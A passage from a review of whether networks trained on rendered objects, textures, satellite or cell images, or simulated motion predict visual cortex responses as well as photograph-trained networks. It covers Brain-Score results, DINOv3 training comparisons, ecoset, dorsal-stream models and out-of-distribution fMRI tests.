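| Trained on rendered images, distance only | 0.399 | 93% | 84% |
| Trained on rendered images, categories | 0.412 | 96% | 91% |
| Trained on ImageNet photographs | 0.430 | 100% | 100% |

The network trained on rendered categories reached about 96% of the ImageNet-trained network's score, but an untrained network reached 55%. Training raised the score by 0.174 with rendered categories and by 0.192 with ImageNet, so the gain from rendered categories was 91% of the gain from ImageNet (last column).

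The average also hides differences between the areas.

| Area | Untrained | Rendered categories | ImageNet | Share of the ImageNet gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.212 | 0.285 | 0.250 | More than all of it |
| V2 | 0.108 | 0.28 | 0.324 | 80% |
| V4 | 0.387 | 0.58 | 0.590 | About 95% |
| IT | 0.246 | 0.501 | 0.557 | 82% |

Networks trained on rendered images predicted V1 better than photograph-trained networks did, V4 about equally well, and V2 and IT clearly worse. The lead in V1 raises the average. Across the other three areas, the category-trained network achieved about 85% of ImageNet's gain. The 82% in IT is the most relevant figure for object recognition.

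The rendered network's lead over the ImageNet network in V1 is small (0.035) and needs careful interpretation. Training on ImageNet raised the V1 score by only 0.038 over random weights, so training of any kind adds little there. Undoing Brain-Score's squaring of the correlations changes the IT share only from 82% to about 85%.

More rendered images did not close the gap. The neural scores levelled off at roughly 1 to 10 million training images. All those images came from the same 548 object models, so further images only showed new views of the same objects. Varying only the number of images cannot show whether more object models would raise the scores.

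### Similar neural scores, very different behaviour

The next table adds the networks' scores on Brain-Score's behavioural benchmark.

| Network | Average neural score | Behavioural score |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered images, distance only | 0.399 | 0.107 |
| Rendered images, categories | 0.412 | 0.440 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.430 | 0.416 |

The category-trained network scored slightly higher than the ImageNet network, perhaps partly because the behavioural benchmark also shows rendered objects on photographed backgrounds.

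On the behavioural test, the distance-trained network scored only a quarter as high as the other two, although its neural score was almost the same. The behavioural test uses the second-to-last layer, and a network trained only to estimate distance does not need to distinguish a dog from a bear in that layer. Neural predictivity, however, can reflect useful features in the middle of the network that the last layers discard. Two networks can therefore be nearly tied in neural predictivity even though one is a poor model of how people recognise objects.

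### Why networks with different goals become similar

Xie and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the networks' representations directly. Networks trained on spatial latents and networks trained on categories had very similar representations in their early and middle layers, but differed more in their later layers.

This helps explain the neural scores. Early and middle layers usually give the best predictions of V1, V2 and V4, so networks that share those layers should predict those areas about equally well. Some of the similarity would be expected anyway, since all the networks have the same structure and learned from the same images.

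Xie and colleagues also looked for a cause in the training images. In TDW-117, an object's category, position, distance and rotation all vary from image to image, whichever of these the network is trained to estimate. The researchers found that when a property varied in the training images, networks learned to represent it even if the labels did not include it.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a thin bench is one metre wide and the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. When the bench faces the camera from 4 metres away, it is 1,000 × 1/4 = 250 pixels wide in the image. Turning it by 60 degrees halves its width as seen from the camera, so from 2 metres away it is also 1,000 × 0.5/2 = 250 pixels wide. A network that estimated distance from width alone would give the same answer for both images, although the distances differ by a factor of two. To get both right,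 it has to account for the bench's rotation, even though it is trained only on distance labels. If every bench in the training set faced the camera, width would be enough, and the network would not need to represent rotation.

The same reasoning applies to shape. The outlines of long and round objects change differently as the objects turn, so a network can estimate distance better if it also represents the object's shape. Estimating a single number can therefore require a rich representation if the images vary enough. Xie and colleagues say this variability partly explains the similarity.

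Networks that estimated spatial latents more accurately also tended to have higher neural scores, as Yamins and colleagues had found for categorisation. If accuracy on either task goes with a better match to the brain, we cannot tell from either correlation which task the ventral stream evolved to solve. Xie and colleagues conclude that researchers should not assume the ventral stream is optimised for categorisation alone.

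### What the monkeys saw: rendered objects in V4 and IT

A close match on Brain-Score's public benchmarks is less informative if the test images resemble one network's training images. The V4 and IT benchmarks use recordings described by Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015) in *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates*. The researchers made the test images by ray-tracing 64 3D models, eight from each of eight categories, and placing each rendered object on a randomly chosen natural background. They used no background twice and made all the images greyscale.

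| Level of variation | Number of images | Position in an image 8 degrees wide | Rotation about each axis | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 640 | Centred | One fixed view | Fixed |
| Medium | 2,560 | Up to 1.2 degrees sideways and 2.4 vertically | Up to 45 degrees either way | 1/1.3 to 1.3 times normal |
| High | 2,560 | Up to 2.4 degrees sideways and 4.8 vertically | Up to 90 degrees either way | 1/1.6 to 1.6 times normal |

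The public benchmark has 3,200 image presentations, according to *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings* (2026). That equals the low and medium sets combined, so the benchmark probably leaves out the hardest images.

Rendering the objects let the researchers put them on random backgrounds and control how hard they were to recognise. In ordinary photographs, planes appear against skies and boats on water, so a neuron or a network can seem to recognise an object when it is responding to the background. Random backgrounds remove most of the link between object and background. Yamins and colleagues found that V4 sites separated the categories as well as IT sites and people did when the objects hardly varied, but fell behind when they varied a lot. Cadieu and colleagues make the same point about networks, which differ clearly from one another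 only when the test images vary enough. They also concede that the images are "arguably not fully" natural.

For a comparison between rendered and photographed training images, the design has two drawbacks.

First, the test images resemble the rendered training set. Every image in both contains a rendered object whose position, size and pose were chosen at random by a program. The ImageNet network learned from photographs, in which objects usually appear in fitting places and photographers choose the angle, so it faces a larger domain gap than the network trained on renders. The resemblance is limited because the monkeys saw greyscale objects from a different renderer on photographs of scenes, and the ImageNet network's training is more relevant to those backgrounds. Even so, the 82% in IT could overstate how well training on rendered images would work if the monkeys had viewed ordinary photographs.

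Second, most of the test images vary in the properties that the spatially trained networks learned to estimate. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that an object's category causes a variance of 100 in the response of an IT site, and that its size separately causes another 100. Features that carry only size would then predict 100/200 = 50% of the variance. If size varied half as much in a set of ordinary photographs, the variance it causes would fall to a quarter, or 25, and the same features would predict only 25/125 = 20%. The network would look much less like the brain, even though neither the network nor the IT site had changed.

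The problem extends beyond Brain-Score, because other datasets also use images of this kind. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* (2024), Ren and Bashivan analyse V4 recordings from three macaques. The dataset's 640 "naturalistic" images are greyscale pictures of rendered objects on natural backgrounds, again with 64 object models in the same eight categories.

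### What the monkeys saw: synthesised textures in V1 and V2

The public benchmarks for V1 and V2 use patches of texture rather than objects. They contain responses from 102 V1 neurons and 103 V2 neurons, according to BERG's *brainscore vision*, the documentation of a tool for simulating brain responses. The recordings come from 13 anaesthetised macaques.

The researchers made these textures from 15 photographs of surfaces. For each photograph, a program applied filters like those of V1 neurons and recorded each filter's average response and the correlations between different filters' responses across positions, orientations and scales. The program then changed an image of random noise step by step until these statistics matched those of the photograph. Different starting noise gave different images of what looks like the same material. Control images matched only the average filter responses,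 so they had the photograph's power spectrum without most of its visible structure. The researchers made 15 images of each kind per photograph, 450 in total, and the public benchmark uses 135 of them.

These textures are synthetic images, much like the noise that Baradad and colleagues adjusted to share statistics with photographs. The textures were designed to distinguish V2 from V1. V1 neurons responded about equally to the textures and the control images, while V2 neurons often responded more strongly to the textures. The difference was significant in 63% of V2 neurons and 15% of V1 neurons.

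This may explain the pattern in Xie and colleagues' scores. V1 neurons are mostly insensitive to the complex structure in photographs, so learning that structure would do little to help a network predict V1. V2 neurons do respond to it, and in V2 the network trained on renders scored clearly lower than the photograph-trained one. ImageNet has far more kinds of natural surface than ThreeDWorld's library of about 500 materials, which may have given the photograph-trained network an advantage in V2. Xie and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. The linear readout was also fitted and tested on only 135 images, so small differences in score could depend on which images were in the set.

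The four public neural benchmarks measure responses to rendered objects and synthesised textures, not ordinary photographs. On these benchmarks, networks trained on rendered images predict neural responses nearly as well as networks trained on photographs.

### Natural images, and work since

Xie and colleagues also submitted networks to Brain-Score's private benchmarks. On three of the private IT benchmarks that use natural images, the spatially trained networks did worse than the category-trained networks on two and better on one. This fits the concern that the public images favour spatial training, but three benchmarks with mixed results are too little evidence to settle the question. The comparison is also between training targets, so it does not show how much training on rendered images itself reduces prediction accuracy. Measuring that would require training networks on the same task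 with rendered images and with photographs, then comparing how well they predict neural responses to photographs.

The researchers note that they did not vary the rendering quality, so it remains unclear whether more realistic images would close the gap to ImageNet in V2 and IT, or whether less realistic ones would have done just as well. They also call for more sensitive measures of how well models match brains, since the present ones give such similar scores to networks trained with different objectives. All of the networks in the main comparison were convolutional, and vision transformers could give different results.

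Later work has mostly focused on training goals. *Improving Unsupervised Task-driven Models of Ventral Visual Stream via Relative Position Predictivity* (2025) combines contrastive learning with the task of predicting relative positions. It reports that networks that do better on this task generally match the brain better, which supports the idea that the ventral stream represents where things are as well as what they are.

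*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) simplifies the training goal in another way, by merging categories into a few very broad ones. The researchers trained convolutional networks and a ViT-B/16 on labels of varying coarseness, then compared them with human fMRI data, macaque recordings and people's similarity judgements. Very coarse labels were enough to produce representations that resembled those of people. Xie and colleagues' distance network learned from a single number per image, so a simple target worked well in both studies. Unlike Brain-Score's public benchmarks, the 2026 study tests on photographs. However, its networks were also trained on photographs, so it provides no evidence about training on rendered images.

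*Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) compared many vision models with fMRI recordings of people watching natural videos and found that very different models reached comparable scores. It proposes treating two models as effectively equivalent when the difference between their scores is small compared with the spread across people. By that standard, the gap of 0.018 between the average scores of the rendered and ImageNet networks might not count as a difference. The gap of 0.056 in IT is larger, but it comes from recordings of only two macaques.

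## Which properties of the training images bring a network closer to the brain?

Xie and colleagues' networks learned only from rendered objects, yet they predicted V4 about as well as a photograph-trained network did, and IT somewhat worse. Three properties of training images could explain such results. The first is photographic realism, which may matter because the visual system develops on light from real surfaces. If so, any large collection of real photographs should work well, and simulated images should do worse. The second is suitable content, meaning the kind of input that a brain area processes. If this matters instead, photographs of the wrong subject should do poorly and simulations of the right one should do well. The third is structure of almost any kind, which may be enough because all sorts of edges and textures teach a network useful filters. Very different training sets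 should then beat random weights by about the same amount.

### Everyday, satellite and microscope images

The most direct comparison of image types comes from Meta, where Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, trained the same vision transformer from scratch on three kinds of picture. DINOv3's self-supervised method needs no labels, so it works on pictures of anything. Each network had 300 million parameters and 24 layers, trained on 10 million images and took the same number of training steps. Only the images differed:

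- everyday photographs, drawn at random from DINOv3's own training set,
- satellite images of the Earth's surface, in which a pixel covers 60 centimetres,
- microscope images of cells, with fluorescent dyes marking parts such as the nucleus.

An earlier version of the paper, *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), lists the sources of the everyday photographs as public Instagram posts, street views and ImageNet.

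The researchers compared the networks with two sets of brain recordings. The Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD) contains fMRI from eight people. The other set contains magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings from four people who viewed 22,500 photographs of objects. MEG measures the weak magnetic fields that neural activity produces outside the head. Unlike fMRI, it follows activity over fractions of a second, but it locates that activity poorly.

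Raugel and colleagues computed three scores. The encoding score is neural predictivity, fitted with ridge regression and reported as a plain correlation. The spatial score tests whether the network's layers follow the same order as the brain's areas, by correlating each brain region's distance from V1 with the depth of the layer that best predicted it. The temporal score tests for the same ordering in time, by correlating each layer's depth with the moment after the picture appeared when that layer best predicted the MEG signal. For example, if layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 predicted the signal best at 100, 150, 250 and 400 milliseconds, the temporal score would be 0.98.

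The next table shows how these scores developed in the largest network, DINOv3 with 7 billion parameters, which trained on 1.7 billion everyday photographs.

| Score | Before training | After training | Point at which the score was halfway to its final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Below zero | 0.96 | 0.7% of training |
| Encoding | 0.03 | 0.09 | 2% of training, about 800 million images |
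| Spatial | Below zero | 0.40 | 4% of training, about 1.6 billion images |

The encoding score looks low because it averages over a great many voxels. The best-predicted voxel reached 0.45.

Training raised all three scores for all three types of image compared. Even a network trained only on pictures of cells, which contain no everyday objects, became more similar to the human brain. Raugel and colleagues conclude that low-level statistics common to very different environments are enough to start building early visual representations. But everyday photographs gave the highest final result on every score and the best predictions in every brain region studied, from V1 to Brodmann area 45 in the prefrontal cortex.

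Realism cannot explain that lead, because satellite images record the real world as faithfully as everyday photographs do. The result also counts against the idea that any structured input will do equally well, even for V1. Content is the best remaining explanation, but the people in the scanners also viewed everyday photographs. This put the networks trained on satellite and cell images at a disadvantage, because they were tested on a kind of image they were not trained on. Raugel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest recording brain responses to other kinds of image. They also cannot tell whether everyday photographs helped through their colours and textures or through the objects in them. They trained only one network per image type, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

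All three image types came from cameras or microscopes. Training a fourth network on 10 million renders or fractals would show where synthetic images fall between cell images and everyday photographs.

Network size had a small effect compared with training. Among versions trained on the same 1.7 billion photographs, the encoding score rose from 0.096 with 21 million parameters to 0.107 with 1.1 billion. Most of this gain came in higher areas, not in V1 and V2.

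### Early areas first, prefrontal areas last

The network came to match different brain regions at different stages of training. Raugel and colleagues measured how long it took to reach half of its final encoding score in each of 15 regions. It reached this point early for V1 and V2 and late for prefrontal regions, and the half-time correlated strongly with a region's distance from V1 (r = 0.91). In the MEG data, the network similarly matched the brain's early responses earlier in training than its late ones (r = 0.84).

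The half-time also correlated with four physical properties of the cortex. Regions that the network matched late tend to

- grow more between infancy and adulthood (r = 0.88),
- have a thicker cortex (r = 0.77),
- have slower activity of their own (r = 0.71),
- contain less myelin, the insulation that speeds up nerve signals (r = −0.85).

Raugel and colleagues suggest that training may model how the visual system matures. However, all four properties change together along the path from V1 to the prefrontal cortex, so the four correlations are not independent evidence. The order of regions is also uncertain. Ranking them by a published map of the path from sensory to higher areas, instead of by distance from V1, lowered the final spatial score from 0.40 to 0.13.

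The amount of training therefore matters when comparing training sets. A network needs relatively few images to match early visual areas, so two training sets can look equivalent there even if one would never lead to a good match in higher areas. This fits the results for rendered objects, where networks trained on renders matched V1 as well as or better than the photograph-trained network, but matched IT less well.

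### A better choice of photographs

If content matters, some sets of everyday photographs should also work better than others. The standard ImageNet set is an odd sample of human experience, with 120 breeds of dog but no category for people. In *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2021) built an alternative called ecoset. They chose 565 categories whose names are common in spoken English and refer to concrete things, including "man", "woman" and "child", and collected more than 1.5 million images. Only 12.7% of these images also appear in ImageNet.

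They then trained two convolutional network designs on each dataset, AlexNet and vNet. AlexNet is an older standard design. VNet has 10 layers, and its units cover larger areas of the image from layer to layer, at about the rate found along the human ventral stream. They trained 10 copies of each combination from different random weights, which shows how much of a difference is due to chance. They compared the networks with human fMRI data using RSA, without reweighting the features. The table shows how much ecoset training raised the share of explainable variance in higher visual cortex that the final layers accounted for.

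| fMRI test images | AlexNet | vNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 natural scenes, 5 people | Up to 13 points | Up to 17 points |
| 92 objects on grey, 15 people | Up to 12 points | Up to 9 points |

The gain remained when Mehrer and colleagues trimmed both datasets to the same number of categories and images. It also appeared in areas of intermediate complexity such as V4, but in V1 to V3 neither dataset had a consistent advantage. Image content therefore seems to matter more in higher areas, where neurons respond to objects.

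Ecoset improved the match most for people and animals, although a smaller share of its categories is animate (19%, against 39% in ImageNet), so the improvement cannot come from having more pictures of animals. Mehrer and colleagues suggest that ecoset has a better choice of categories, and that naming a "dog" is closer to what people do than telling 120 breeds apart. The second suggestion is about the labels rather than the images, and the experiment cannot separate their effects because ecoset changed both. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* gives some reason to think the labels matter, because very broad labels were enough to produce human-like representations in that study.

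The size of the gain may also depend on the measure. Plain RSA is sensitive to the proportions of a network's features, so training on ecoset may mainly have brought those proportions closer to the brain's. Mehrer and colleagues left out reweighting because they wanted a good model to have both the brain's features and their proportions. They call ecoset's benefits modest.

*A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell et al., 2024) compared 224 existing models with fMRI data from higher visual cortex, grouping the models so that one factor varied while others stayed about the same. Convolutional networks and transformers predicted brain activity almost equally well, and so did models with different training goals. The training images made the largest and most consistent difference. This agrees with the ecoset result across a much wider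 range of models. However, image collections differ in size, variety and subject all at once, so the comparison does not show which property is responsible.

In a smaller study, the training goal made little difference. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* (2022) compared a self-supervised network with a counterpart trained to categorize images. On both sets of test images and in each of three parts of the visual cortex, the shares of explainable variance the two networks accounted for differed by at most 9 percentage points. The choice of test images mattered far more. In the part furthest along the ventral stream, the self-supervised network accounted for 94% with the set that varied the orientation of objects and 32% with the set that showed inanimate objects.

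### Simulated motion and the dorsal stream

A second chain of areas, the dorsal stream, runs from V1 towards the top of the brain and deals with motion and space. It includes the middle temporal area (MT) and the medial superior temporal area (MST). Models of this stream are good for testing which training content brings a network closer to the brain, because simulators can produce unlimited motion with known causes.

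When an observer moves, the image of the surroundings moves across the retina in a pattern called optic flow. Walking straight ahead at speed v shortens the distance Z in the projection formula u = f·X/Z, so a point at position u in the image drifts outwards at

speed in the image = u·v/Z

At a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second, a point 100 pixels from the centre and 10 metres away moves at 100 × 1.5/10 = 15 pixels per second. A point at the same place in the image but 5 metres away moves at 30 pixels per second. Turning the eyes adds a motion that does not depend on distance. The flow therefore carries information about the observer's heading, the distance of objects and the movement of the eyes, but their effects are mixed together.

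Mineault, Bakhtiari and colleagues (2021), in *Your head is there to move you around*, proposed that dorsal neurons have their properties because an animal must keep track of its own movement. They trained a network called DorsalNet to estimate self-motion from video made in AirSim, a drone simulator. The simulator moved the camera, so it could supply the true motion for every clip. The network's filters span several frames as well as an area of the image, so they can respond to movement.

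Mineault and colleagues compared DorsalNet with a network trained to recognise human actions in natural video and with a hand-designed bank of moving edge detectors. They concluded that the dorsal stream is optimised for estimating self-motion. DorsalNet's units developed response patterns like those of dorsal neurons, and the network set a new record for predicting their activity, according to Hadi Vafaii's dissertation, *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024). A network trained on rendered video can therefore match dorsal activity well. The comparison does not show that rendered video is better than natural video, because the two networks were also trained on different tasks.

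Vafaii, Yates and Butts (2023), in *Hierarchical VAEs provide a normative account of motion processing*, used training data even less like photographs. Their program, Retinal Optic Flow Learning, directly generates the direction and speed of movement at each place, without colours, textures or recognisable objects. The program controls what causes the motion, such as the observer's own movement.

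Vafaii and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder to compress simulated optic-flow patterns into a small set of numbers and rebuild them. The autoencoder learned without being told how the observer moved, whereas DorsalNet was trained on the correct answers. A "hierarchical" version, which arranges the compressed numbers in several levels from coarse to fine, predicted the responses of neurons in the motion pathway much better than DorsalNet did on the same dataset. The two networks also differ in design and training data, so the improvement cannot be credited to the optic-flow patterns alone. But Vafaii and colleagues also varied the causes of motion, and the match to neurons depended on them, which is evidence that the content of the simulation matters. The results also show that a good match in this part of the brain does not require realistic pictures.

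Both studies used small sets of neurons, which limited how finely they could compare models. Before 2026, the largest dataset of dorsal responses to natural video had 45 neurons. For *STSBench*, Trepka, Xia and colleagues (2026) recorded 2,244 neurons in and around MT and MST while two macaques watched about 4,500 clips, each 200 milliseconds long, from video that people had filmed with head-mounted cameras.

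Trepka and colleagues tested the self-motion network, the action-recognition network and the bank of edge detectors on these neurons. They also trained new convolutional networks directly on the recordings, adjusting every filter to predict the neurons' responses. These networks predicted the responses better than all the earlier models, and they improved with depth up to five layers. In a one-layer version, 10 of the 32 filters resembled the textbook model of MT, a drifting pattern of stripes. Others responded to rotation or colour, which that model leaves out.

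This weakens the claim that self-motion explains the dorsal stream, since neurons in MT and MST respond predictably to things that the self-motion features miss. It does not show that simulated training was the problem, because the new networks were trained on the neurons' own responses and on the same kind of video as the test, while DorsalNet's filters stayed frozen after training on simulated drone footage. The action-recognition network was trained on natural video, and it also predicted the neurons less accurately than the new networks did. Its early layers predicted the neurons better than its late ones, so MT and MST seem to represent simpler features than those needed to name an action.

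### What untrained networks already match

In Xie and colleagues' tests, a network with random weights reached 55% of the photograph-trained network's average neural score. In Raugel and colleagues' study, the figure was about a third (0.03 versus 0.09). They also tested seven other vision models, including convolutional networks, and training consistently raised the scores. The untrained versions differed more from one another than the trained ones did, probably because their designs were the only difference between them.

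*Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026), by the independent researcher Leutenegger, reports that training on photographs makes a network's match to V1 worse. Leutenegger trained small convolutional networks on 8,000 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels and compared them with fMRI data from three people. After one pass through the pictures, the RSA score for V1 fell from 0.102 to 0.011. If training on natural images really moved a network away from V1, none of the explanations based on training images could hold for that area.

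Leutenegger has since withdrawn this conclusion, partly because the result depended on the size of the test images. In *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026), the untrained network led at 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for such tests, but not at the size the networks had trained on. A later reanalysis showed that the lead at 224 pixels depended on how the analysis treated each unit's average activity. The table gives the difference between the untrained and the trained network in V1 for the same three people.

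| Analysis | Untrained minus trained |
|---|---|
| RSA, test images of 224 pixels | +0.030 |
| RSA, test images of 32 pixels | −0.001 |
| RSA, 224 pixels, each unit's activity standardised | −0.011 |
| Neural predictivity, 224 pixels | −0.021 to −0.045 |

Leutenegger then compared the two networks under 28 distinct ways of running the RSA. The untrained network was clearly ahead in 5, the trained one in 9, and neither in the other 14. The scores were also tiny. Each image's average brightness alone matched V1 as well as the untrained network did (0.054 against 0.053). This dataset is therefore not sensitive enough to settle whether training helps in V1, and the original result is no longer a reason to think that training makes the match worse.

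In LOC, an object-selective region of the human brain, the trained network still scored higher than the untrained one at both image sizes, by 0.012 and 0.011, and did so after standardisation too. The effect is small, but it agrees with the larger gains from training that Xie and colleagues found in IT. The first paper in Leutenegger's series, *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), recommends that every comparison include an untrained network of the same design, tested at the training resolution too.

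### Learning only the statistics of photographs

Between random weights and full training lies a network that learns nothing but the statistics of its input. Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *Rapid unsupervised alignment with the natural image manifold*, built one layer at a time:

1. Apply a fixed set of wavelet filters. This step increases the number of channels, meaning separate maps of filter responses.
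2. Pass 100,000 ImageNet photographs through the layer and record the responses.
3. Find the combinations of channels that vary most across the photographs, called the principal components. Keep the strongest K of them and use them as the layer's weights.
4. Use the result as input to the next layer.

For example, suppose two channels each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, because edges that excite one usually excite the other. Their sum, divided by √2, has a variance of 1.8, and their difference, divided by √2, has a variance of 0.2. Keeping only the sum halves the number of channels and preserves 1.8/2 = 90% of the variance. The procedure uses no labels and no error signal from later layers.

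Passi and colleagues tested the network on the ventral stream in NSD. Its layers up to the middle predicted brain responses as well as those of a network of the same design trained to classify ImageNet. A version with random weights in place of the principal components did much worse. They then trained the networks to classify a smaller set of ImageNet photographs. Freezing the first half of the layers at the weights from the statistical procedure made little difference to classification accuracy or the match with the brain.

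In the early and middle parts of a network, much of what training adds may be information about which simple features occur together in photographs. Objects, labels and a sophisticated training goal seem to matter mainly in the later parts. The wavelet filters also contribute, since they resemble V1 neurons before any training.

Passi and colleagues' experiment gives the best reason to expect that some synthetic images could replace photographs for early visual areas. But they computed principal components only from photographs, so their experiment doesn't show whether the wavelet statistics of photographs are enough to match the brain. Computing the components from Baradad and colleagues' noise, which shares those statistics, would test this. Raugel and colleagues' V1 result is a reason for caution, because even in V1, networks trained on satellite or cell images matched the brain less well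 than networks trained on everyday images.

### Do networks match brains because both model the same world?

Networks with different designs, training objectives and training images often end up with similar representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that this happens because networks are converging on one representation, a statistical model of the reality that produces all the data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. Photographs and sentences are likewise partial records of one world, so on this view a network that learns enough from either should recover the same structure.

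Huh and colleagues measure convergence by comparing the nearest neighbours of each image in two networks. If the three images closest to a photograph of a lake are B, C and D in one network and B, D and F in the other, the networks share two of three neighbours and score 0.67 for that photograph. The alignment of the two networks is the average score over all images. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more downstream tasks were more similar to one another. Weak models differed from the strong ones and from each other. Language models that were better at predicting text also aligned better with vision models.

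Huh and colleagues give three reasons why networks should converge on similar representations as they grow. Fewer representations can solve many tasks than can solve a few, so adding tasks and data narrows the choice. A larger network is also more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend to find simple fits to their data, and this tendency grows stronger with size, which leaves fewer solutions. Huh and colleagues extend the argument to brains, which also have to extract structure from images and sounds.

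Several results fit this view. Xie and colleagues' networks had similar early and middle layers whether they learned to estimate distance or to name categories. Larger versions of DINOv3 matched the brain slightly better than smaller ones. Huh and colleagues also cite an experiment that joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple linear connection. The combined network still worked when one part had trained on ImageNet and the other on Places365, and early layers were easier to exchange than late ones. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026) broke down the representations of 162 vision models into separate dimensions and found that many recurred across models. Shared dimensions were easier for people to interpret than those found in only one model. They also better predicted which of three objects people would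 pick as the odd one out (42% against 37%, with chance at 33%). No single factor, including the training images, explained why some dimensions were shared.

Other results challenge the hypothesis. Satellite images and everyday photographs show the same planet, but networks trained on them did not match the brain equally well. Networks trained on ImageNet and ecoset, both collections of everyday photographs, also differed in how well they matched higher visual cortex. Huh and colleagues partly account for this by conceding that different views of the world may capture different information, which limits how far networks can converge. A satellite image contains nothing about faces, for instance. This concession makes the hypothesis more plausible but harder to test, because almost any failure to converge could be due to missing information.

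The dorsal stream raises a different difficulty for the idea of convergence on a single representation. MT and IT belong to the same brain, but they represent the world differently, and the networks that best predict each area were trained on different things. Convergence would then have to mean a larger system that contains both representations, as Huh and colleagues' argument about many tasks would suggest. Untrained networks are a further complication, because if random weights already give a third or more of the score, part of the match to the brain comes from the designed filters and layers rather than from a shared model of the world.

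The hypothesis predicts that the gap between networks trained on different kinds of images should shrink as data, tasks and network size increase, if the images contain the necessary information. A gap between networks trained on 10 million images each therefore does not refute it. Raugel and colleagues compared image types at only one network size and one dataset size. Xie and colleagues increased the number of rendered images but not the variety of objects in them. Repeating either experiment with larger networks and increasingly varied content would show whether the remaining differences come from the kind of image or only from training sets that cover too little of the world.

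## Could the tests be missing a difference?

Xie and colleagues' category-trained network learned only from rendered images, yet its average neural score (0.412) was close to the photograph-trained network's (0.430). This similarity means little if the test gives similar scores to almost every trained network. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in which hundreds of models scored within r = 0.1 of each other in predicting high-level visual cortex, despite major differences in design and training goal.

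Networks with similar scores may also explain different parts of the neural response. According to Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, networks explain only about half of the variance in IT neurons, and scores have stayed at a similar level for ten years. Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, found that combining the predictions of several networks predicted V4 neurons better than single networks did. Some of that gain could come from averaging out errors in the fitted readouts, but it suggests that the networks do not all explain the same part of the response.

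### Testing on new kinds of images

An out-of-distribution test fits the linear readout on one kind of image and tests it on another. If the readout relies on a coincidence in the first kind, such as fur appearing with animal faces, it should fail on the second.

For *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2026) scanned the eight people from the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD) again while they viewed 284 artificial images. The new dataset, NSD-synthetic, includes 112 spiral gratings, 64 images of coloured noise and 40 single words. It also has a few natural scenes and altered versions of them, such as upside-down copies and line drawings. The researchers fitted readouts on responses to NSD's ordinary scenes, then used them to predict responses to held-out scenes and to the artificial images. They divided the explained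 variance by each dataset's noise ceiling.

Prediction was worse for the artificial images than for natural scenes in both early and higher visual areas (p = 10⁻⁷ across the eight people). Noisy recordings cannot explain the drop, because the artificial images produced more reliable responses. Readouts from a vision transformer explained 40.2% of the explainable variance for the altered scenes, about as much as for new natural scenes, but only 13.4% for the spiral gratings. Prediction was generally worse for classes of images whose brain responses were further from the responses to natural scenes (rank correlation −0.36).

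Part of the drop comes from the separate scanning session in which participants viewed the artificial images, not from the images themselves. When Gifford and colleagues also used separate sessions for fitting and testing on natural scenes, the score fell by 6.5 percentage points, but scores on the artificial images were still lower.

The new images also separated networks that were close together on natural scenes. The network trained with MoCo, a contrastive learning method, had the same ResNet-50 design as the supervised network.

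| Networks compared | Natural scenes | Artificial images |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet and ViT-B/32 | AlexNet ahead in lower areas, ViT in higher ones, by up to 10 points | ViT ahead in lower and higher areas, by up to 25 points |
| Supervised ResNet-50 and MoCo | MoCo ahead in lower areas, supervised network in higher ones, by up to 5 points | MoCo ahead in lower and higher areas, by up to 10 points |

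Gifford and colleagues suggest that MoCo did better on the artificial images because its training images were more like them than ordinary photographs are. Contrastive learning alters each photograph, for instance by blurring it or removing its colour. They did not test this explanation, and they compared only one pair of networks. But Ren and Bashivan also found that MoCo improved out-of-distribution prediction, in their case for macaque V4 neurons.

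If Gifford and colleagues are right, NSD-synthetic may favour some networks trained on synthetic images. Its coloured noise and gratings look much more like shader images or statistical noise than like photographs. A network trained on shaders or noise might therefore score highly because the test images are familiar, just as Brain-Score's rendered objects may favour networks trained on renders. The test images are also mostly simple patterns, which drive early visual areas more strongly than higher ones. Gifford and colleagues therefore consider the dataset most reliable for testing models of early areas, but the clearest gaps between Xie and colleagues' networks were in V2 and IT.

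Natural scenes can also provide an out-of-distribution test. Gifford and colleagues sorted NSD's images into 15 groups by the brain responses they produced and held out 284 images from the most unusual group. Prediction accuracy for these images was between that for ordinary held-out scenes and that for the artificial images. This test would not favor networks trained on noise.

### Robust networks and V4

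Ren and Bashivan tested 38 networks on macaque V4 recordings. They fitted readouts on pictures of rendered objects, then tested them on new pictures of the same kind and on abstract patterns made by an optimisation program. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50.

| Correlation between prediction and response | Rendered objects | Abstract patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.6 | 85% of sites | 38% of sites |
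| Below 0.4 | None | 40% of sites |

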